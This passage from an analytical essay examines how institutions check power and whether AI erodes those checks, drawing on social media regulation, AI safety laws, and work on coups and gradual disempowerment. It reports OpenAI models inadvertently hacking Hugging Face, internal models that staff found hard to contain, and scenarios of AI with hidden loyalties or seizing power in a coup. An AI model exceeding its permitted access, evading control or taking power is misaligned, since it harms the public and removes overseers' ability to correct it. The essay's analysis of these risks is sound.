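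The EU has been quicker to write new rules than to enforce existing ones. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. A European ban on AI tools for making such images took effect in December 2026. The Commission already had the power to investigate X under the Digital Services Act and used it, but it had not fined the company over Grok when the ban took effect.

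### Australia's age limit

Australia adopted a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, published its first results in July 2026. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent in December to 42.1 per cent in March. But the share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before and that their parents knew less about it. That may be a drawback of the law, since children who are online in secret may be slower to tell a parent when something goes wrong.

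Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) summarises a smaller study that followed 408 adolescents and found that 15 to 19 per cent used fake accounts. Daily social media use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. If use would also have risen in the younger groups without the law, then the law had some effect. The comparison is rough, though, because teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older.

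The regulator blames weak age checks by the platforms. Three months is also a short time to change a habit. In March the regulator announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it had not finished them by the end of July. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million, about as much as Meta earns in an hour and a half, and in June the government announced plans to double it. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that ministers compare the limit to the minimum drinking age. Teenagers also get round the drinking age, and few people think it should be abolished.

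### American juries

Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers for injured children therefore sued the companies over how they designed their products and what they told the public.

Evidence came from inside Meta in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, released internal documents to journalists and regulators. Some described 2019 research in which about one in three teenage girls with body-image problems said Instagram made those problems worse. New Mexico's investigators posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received and how Meta responded, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The state sued in 2023.

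ASIS's *Two Juries Hold Social Media Companies Liable for Harming Minors* (2026) reports two verdicts from one week in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Meta was ordered to pay $4.2 million of that, and Google, which owns YouTube, the rest. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Her lawsuit was a test case for thousands of similar ones, so the companies could owe far more than $6 million. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

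In August a judge ordered Meta to protect young users better and to pay New Mexico another $567 million for treatment and prevention (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). In September a jury in a separate New Mexico case found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, about privacy, hate speech and other subjects. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported the penalty in October. The $25 billion equals about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue and roughly $12,000 for every resident of New Mexico, which gives appeal judges a reason to examine it closely.

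Seven years passed between Meta's research on teenage girls and the first verdicts, and appeals may take several more. Still, these cases support the optimists. A small state and a single plaintiff beat some of the world's richest companies in jury trials, and documents that one employee released had helped start the wave of lawsuits.

### Which AI rules bind

Governments have acted sooner on AI than they did on social media. The main rules for frontier developers are a mix of laws and promises.

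| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish staff who report grave dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
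| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Document models and, for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Starts in December 2027 instead of August 2026, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Manage risks and keep people in charge of systems used in areas such as hiring |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

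The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI largely because the technical standards companies need to follow were not ready. Some older laws also apply to AI. Peers notes that in August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act by classing it as a very large search engine.

The American state laws leave most of the substance to developers, who write their own safety frameworks. The state can penalise a developer that fails to publish its framework or follow it. A published framework is better than an unpublished promise because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the text, but a vague one is hard to violate. The fines are also tiny. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about every five minutes at July's rate.

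President Trump and the companies call their agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had accepted the auditor deadline, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both dates are promises, so a company that misses one will not have broken the law. The auditors' independence matters more than the deadline. An AI developer that picks its auditor and edits the report would repeat the arrangement behind the government's first study of leaded petrol.

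### Doubts inside the AI companies

Some developers have admitted mistakes and held back products. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in August that it could have reacted sooner. Publishing an unflattering account within weeks is what a self-correcting institution should do, although OpenAI was reporting on itself. In September it said its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest hacking capabilities. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to convince investors that they were growing fast.

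Other employees have given up on correcting their companies from inside. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

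In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff had found those models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

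Neither the resignations nor the Axios report shows how most staff feel, because satisfied employees seldom resign or call a reporter. But the warnings are more credible than an outsider's would be. Robinson had seen the tests that the public reads about only in summary, and both he and Coxon gave up well-paid jobs. Employees in a similar position at Morton Thiokol and the Dutch tax authority turned out to be right.

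Anthropic's reply also shows a gap in rules that focus on products. A model that no customer can use might still escape its developer's control or help staff build a stronger model. SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find when using models internally. Its whistleblower protection is narrower than the Axios story might suggest. It covers certain safety staff who go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company, but not those who go to journalists.

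### A repair that was ready in advance

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. In their joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The replacement standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) do not have these weaknesses.

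NIST had started looking for replacements in 2016 because a large quantum computer could break the cryptographic methods in common use. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but NIST published its first standards in August 2024, so replacements already existed when a different threat appeared. The companies told the US government before the public, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged a faster switch. Eight technology companies backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

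The case is a counterexample to Bostrom's worry that institutions learn only from disasters. Cryptographers acted on a theoretical warning, partly because they expect every method to fail eventually and reward people for breaking them. They also had some luck, since NIST was preparing for quantum computers, not AI. If the models had found a flaw in the new mathematics instead, cryptographers might have had nothing to switch to.

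That is a realistic danger. In July researchers used an Anthropic model to weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the attack affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because engineers were still choosing what to adopt.

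Even after a standard is published, banks, hospitals and phone makers each have to replace their own software, and some will be late. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages in the past may be able to read them once the old methods fail, and no update can prevent that. Outsiders cannot examine the discovery because the companies are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers, but The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the finding was new and valid.

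### The weakest step

Enforcement has been the weakest step for social media. Journalists, researchers and Meta's own staff found the problems early, and reports reached the public by 2021. Australia's parliament moved quickly to ban children from the platforms, but most of the children it meant to keep off were still there three months after the ban took effect. The European Commission has taken more than a year and a half to issue each of its fines, and may then have to defend them in court.

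With AI, the larger problem comes one step earlier, because few outsiders have the authority to decide that a system is too dangerous. The three state laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but that would not stop the company from training or using the model in California. Detection is also less reliable than it looks, because outsiders learn about the strongest models mostly from the companies that built them. Even so, the companies' tests and their employees' warnings have already produced enough evidence to act on, though for now mainly the companies' own executives can do so.

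## Whether AI removes the conditions that past checks relied on

Past checks constrained people. Auditors could expose a mayor, prosecutors could charge Montesinos, and the crown could fine its printers. Those people also needed help from others, who could report them or refuse to help. If AI systems make more of the decisions and do more of the work, the historical record may be a poor guide.

### Tools and agents

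Harari thinks AI differs from all earlier technology because it makes decisions. In a July 2026 interview with El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*), he distinguished tools from agents. A tool can be very dangerous, but someone else decides how to use it, as when a person chooses whether to use a knife for murder or for making a salad. An agent makes decisions itself, so an AI system guiding a drone could choose which building to hit, and might also invent a weapon nobody had thought of. Harari told Gardels that people decide what to print on a press, whereas AI may come to decide which books to print and which new AIs to develop.

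Courts act as a check by looking for a person who made a choice. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had intended it. A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent in such a case, and the harm may be over before anyone knows that a decision needs review.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls Harari's view "erroneous but increasingly dominant" and argues that AI is a tool. That word is worth keeping partly because companies choose to train these systems and connect them to the internet, and talk of agents may give them an excuse. The law can also hold people responsible for things that act without orders, such as a dog that bites a stranger. Automated decisions have some precedent too, since Robodebt calculated debts without an official looking at each case. But Robodebt could only send demands for money, while an AI agent can write software, contact people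 and change its plan when something blocks it. Making the owner pay for harm afterwards does not ensure that anyone can stop the agent in time.

### Whether the less intelligent can govern the more intelligent

Harari went further in London on 5 October 2026. According to The Nerve, he said that history and evolution offer no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and gave the example that chickens do not control humans.

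Taken literally, this claim is wrong. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it can make a dog bite. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2025 that a baby controls its mother. Harari himself had told Gardels that nuclear physicists usually take orders from experts in mythology or ideology, citing Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union.

Laypeople govern experts without matching their knowledge. A patient who cannot judge an operation can still sue the surgeon, and a regulator can take away the surgeon's licence. Jurors cannot test a ballistics report, but the defence can hire a rival expert to challenge it. American generals command the troops, but Congress controls their funding and the president can dismiss them. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, even though MacArthur was very popular and knew far more about war than Truman did.

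The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* treats AI models as information-processing systems, like markets and bureaucracies. The officials in a large ministry together know far more than their minister. The minister can still give them orders and change the ministry's budget, though Weber was right that officials use their knowledge to resist.

These arrangements rely on the experts being human. A surgeon needs a salary, fears prison and is not vastly more intelligent than the judge. Developers can retrain an AI system or switch it off, but only if they notice a problem and the system cannot stop them. Rivalry works as a check only if the rivals are independent. If each of three advisers would hide a certain fault one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would hide it only one time in a thousand, but three copies of the same model might all hide it one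 time in ten. Using models from different companies should help, but less so if they learned from similar data. Divided authority has the same weakness if one AI system drafts both the general's plans and the budget meant to limit them.

Hinton's example is also limited, because evolution gave mothers a strong attachment to their babies and nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a reliable equivalent.

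Still, people build AI and choose how to train it, while chickens had no such control over humans. People also own the buildings where AI runs and decide what to connect it to. Harari agrees that people are still in control and could remain so, which is why he opposes a race to superintelligence. His claim is more useful as a warning against giving up these advantages than as a law of history. People may already be losing one advantage, the ability to monitor models, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 is becoming harder.

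### Rulers who need other people

A second argument begins with the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. It does not depend on AI being cleverer than people.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. The army's commanders would not fire on the rebels, so the elected government fled. But officials in the ministries ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off electricity. He gave up after four days. The army's refusal had helped the coup, so refusal does not always protect democracy, but because people can refuse, anyone who wants to rule has to persuade, pay or frighten a great many of them.

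Taxes gave people similar leverage. English kings called parliaments largely because they needed money for wars, and parliaments demanded concessions in return. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, warns that a government that depends on revenue from AI would have less reason to care about its citizens, and compares it to states that rely mainly on oil.

The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies, so the paper overstates its case when it says that most people there, as in Venezuela, live in abject poverty. Citizens of the two countries have far more comfort than political power, which is arguably a better warning about AI than poverty is. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so checks that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. The paper recommends that governments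 pass the tax early for a similar reason. Although a tax could replace lost wages, it would not restore workers' power to strike.

### Losing control without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that societies have served human interests largely because they needed human work, and that people could lose control even if no AI system tries to seize it. Firms would replace workers with AI, governments would replace officials with it, and people would spend more time on culture that AI produces. Each step would look sensible to whoever takes it, and a firm or state that held back might lose to a rival.

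The changes can also reinforce one another. Suppose a firm automates most of its jobs and uses the savings to lobby for weaker labour laws. Its former workers pay less tax and can no longer threaten to strike, so the government has less reason to listen to them when the firm lobbies to weaken the laws further.

AI may remove the conditions that past checks relied on without fully automating work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but leave value judgements to the AI, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it. The study examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe risk of this kind of disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand.

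Armies face strong pressure to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will inevitably conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a government can decide that some delays are worth having. Stanislav Petrov's hesitation in 1983, for example, was much safer than a faster automatic response would have been.

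In his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income that used to go to workers will go to the owners of capital, who are also people. The leaders of the main AI companies and states could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to coordinate. A gradual process would also leave time to respond. Davidson guesses that every human losing power, despite AI doing what people intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

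Kulveit answered that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say over tax rates. The example also partly supports Davidson, because kings resisted losing their power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and in 1688 its leaders helped to drive out James II. Today's owners of AI might resist too. But the outcome Davidson considers more likely would also leave most people without leverage.

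*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) instead objects that gradual scenarios describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out organised opposition, which disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

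This is a fair criticism, but the writers won while studios still needed them. A studio that could make equally popular programmes without writers would have little to fear from a strike. Organised resistance therefore has the best chance while employers and governments depend on the people resisting. Votes may last longer than strikes as a source of power. Pensioners do not work, yet politicians in democracies compete hard for their support. But that influence depends on someone counting the votes and making the loser leave office.

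### Coups with fewer accomplices

A small group could also take power deliberately. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

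A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. Suppose it needs 50 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰). If AI systems that never report anything replace 45 of those people, the chance of secrecy rises to about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). AI systems that refuse to take part, or that alert someone outside, would make the plot harder. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with plots, let others inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving a few people sole access to the strongest capabilities.

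A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI, because any humans supervising it might expose the plot. An AI system with its own goals could then take power for itself. This risk should worry a careful plotter, but an overconfident one might try anyway, and everyone else would be worse off whether the plotter or the AI took power.

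A coup still needs people to carry it out, because AI cannot yet control a city and most soldiers and civil servants are human. The risk of a coup grows as governments automate these jobs, so safeguards need to be in place first.

### Institutions that hand over their judgement

Checks could also weaken without anyone trying to seize power, if courts, universities and newspapers rely too much on AI. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of a field, such as law or medicine, rather than organisations such as courts and hospitals.

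They give three reasons. First, people who leave their work to AI lose skills, and experienced staff no longer pass on what they know. Second, AI hides the rules behind a decision. If an insurer's software refuses a medical bill, the patient may learn that treatment costs more but not whether the refusal was justified. Third, people who deal with machines instead of colleagues have fewer chances to disagree, build trust and develop a shared purpose.

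The loss of expertise would especially damage detection. Sandra Palmen was a legal adviser who had examined her colleagues' work, so she recognised that the Dutch tax authority had broken the law. If software handled such cases from start to finish, fewer employees would know enough to write a memo like hers.

In an abstract reproduced in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, says Hartzog and Silbey seem to be comparing AI with institutions as they ought to work. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, quotes his example of people who cannot get a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect AI advice is often no advice at all.

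The British and Dutch scandals partly support Perlman, since human judges and officials made terrible decisions long before they had modern AI. But they also support Hartzog and Silbey, because English courts presumed that Horizon was reliable and made defendants show otherwise. The most important condition is that someone can inspect an automated decision and overturn it.

Hartzog and Silbey offer weaker support for their claim that AI can only look backwards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found cryptographic weaknesses that human experts had missed, which is evidence against it. Their "death sentence" for institutions is also a prediction, and they have no measurements of institutions dying. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the debate for Jotwell, thinks institutions were already losing authority and that AI may speed up the decline. His view is easier to defend, and it leaves open how much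 of the decline AI causes.

The historian Jill Lepore worries more about who controls the machines. *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) describes a state in which machines make public decisions without people's consent and corporations control the machines. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports that she thinks companies are building this state quickly but have not completed it. They filter the news and political information people receive, while digital systems sort citizens into groups and isolate them from one another. Lepore denies that any of this is inevitable.

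Lepore's account may underestimate governments. The White House, not a technology company, set out to combine federal databases in 2025, and the European Commission has fined several large platforms. Governments can also restrict the electricity, land and chips that AI companies need. A government that uses corporate AI to escape its own courts may be as dangerous as a company that replaces the government. Lepore also says that people do not want AI or data centres. Opinion is probably more mixed, since many people already use generative AI, though someone can use a chatbot and still oppose a data centre nearby.

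### Whether AI helps dictators

Harari thinks AI might relieve the overload that hampered Soviet planners, but he told Gardels that it also threatens the dictator. Generals, governors and relatives overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, and no democratic revolution ever toppled one. A ruler who brings in a powerful AI system may be adding another dangerous subordinate. It would need to influence only the ruler, who is often paranoid, to influence the whole state.

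Modern evidence supports the point about insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. Replacing disloyal officers with AI could therefore protect a dictator against the most common threat, if the AI is loyal. Dictators have long set rival security services to watch one another, and they might do the same with AI systems from different developers. As with expert advisers, this works only if the systems' faults are independent.

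*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, offers evidence on how AI helps a regime control the public. It compares reports of unrest in China with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest.

This shows that officials expected the technology to help, but not that it worked, since protests might have died down anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to test its effect, because people are more likely to protest on a pleasant day than in heavy rain. In places that had bought more facial recognition, good weather increased protests by less than it otherwise would have.

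Firms that won these contracts also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the two years afterwards than in the two years before, including products for private customers. Government spending on repression can therefore fund innovation, which is evidence against the hope that dictatorships will always fall behind technologically.

The study is limited because authorities also bought better cameras, so facial recognition may not explain the whole effect, and because news reports miss many small protests. Surveillance did not stop people in several Chinese cities from protesting against Covid restrictions in November 2022. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the police tracked down some of the protesters. Cameras also don't stop officials from lying to their superiors, so a modern Mao could use them to find a critic like Peng Dehuai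 and still not learn that the harvest figures were false.

### AI as an aid to oversight

The same abilities can help people check the powerful. Auditors and journalists often have more records than they can read, and AI greatly reduces the work of reading them. California requires its counties to find and strike out clauses in old property deeds that once barred people of certain races from buying homes. Santa Clara County holds more than 24 million property documents. Stanford researchers trained a language model to find the clauses there, and in 2025 they estimated that it had saved 86,500 hours of human work, though people still had to review what it found.

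AI can also find errors that experts have missed. In 2025 Federico Bianchi and colleagues used an AI system to check published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. That figure does not measure how many errors the system missed, and most of the errors it found were minor. A journal could still run such a check before publication, instead of waiting years for a retraction. The attack on HAWK was a similar success for cryptography, because it came before anyone relied on the scheme.

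Legal help may become cheaper too. In a 2025 experiment by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students did legal tasks with and without AI. AI raised their productivity by about 34 to 140 per cent in most cases, depending on the tool and the task. If legal aid lawyers gained as much, they could represent more people like Deanna Amato, whose test case helped end Robodebt. One of the two tools also increased the number of invented facts and sources, which is a serious problem for people who have no lawyer to catch them.

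When complaints become easier to write, they can overwhelm the people who have to answer them. STOC's reviewers received about twice as many papers once AI made writing them easier, and a tribunal could see a similar increase in appeals. It might use AI to sort them, but if the same software had made the original decision, the appeal would offer little independent review. Governments can also use these tools against citizens. Britain's government said in September 2025 that it had recovered a record £480 million from fraud in a year with the help of AI and data matching. Recovering that money is useful, but a system that flags suspected fraud can repeat the mistakes of the Dutch system.

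Lack of access to records limits how much AI can help. A chatbot could have explained to a subpostmaster in 2005 how to challenge Horizon's figures, and might have put them in touch with others with the same problem. But it could not have read Fujitsu's list of known bugs, which the subpostmasters got only by going to court together.
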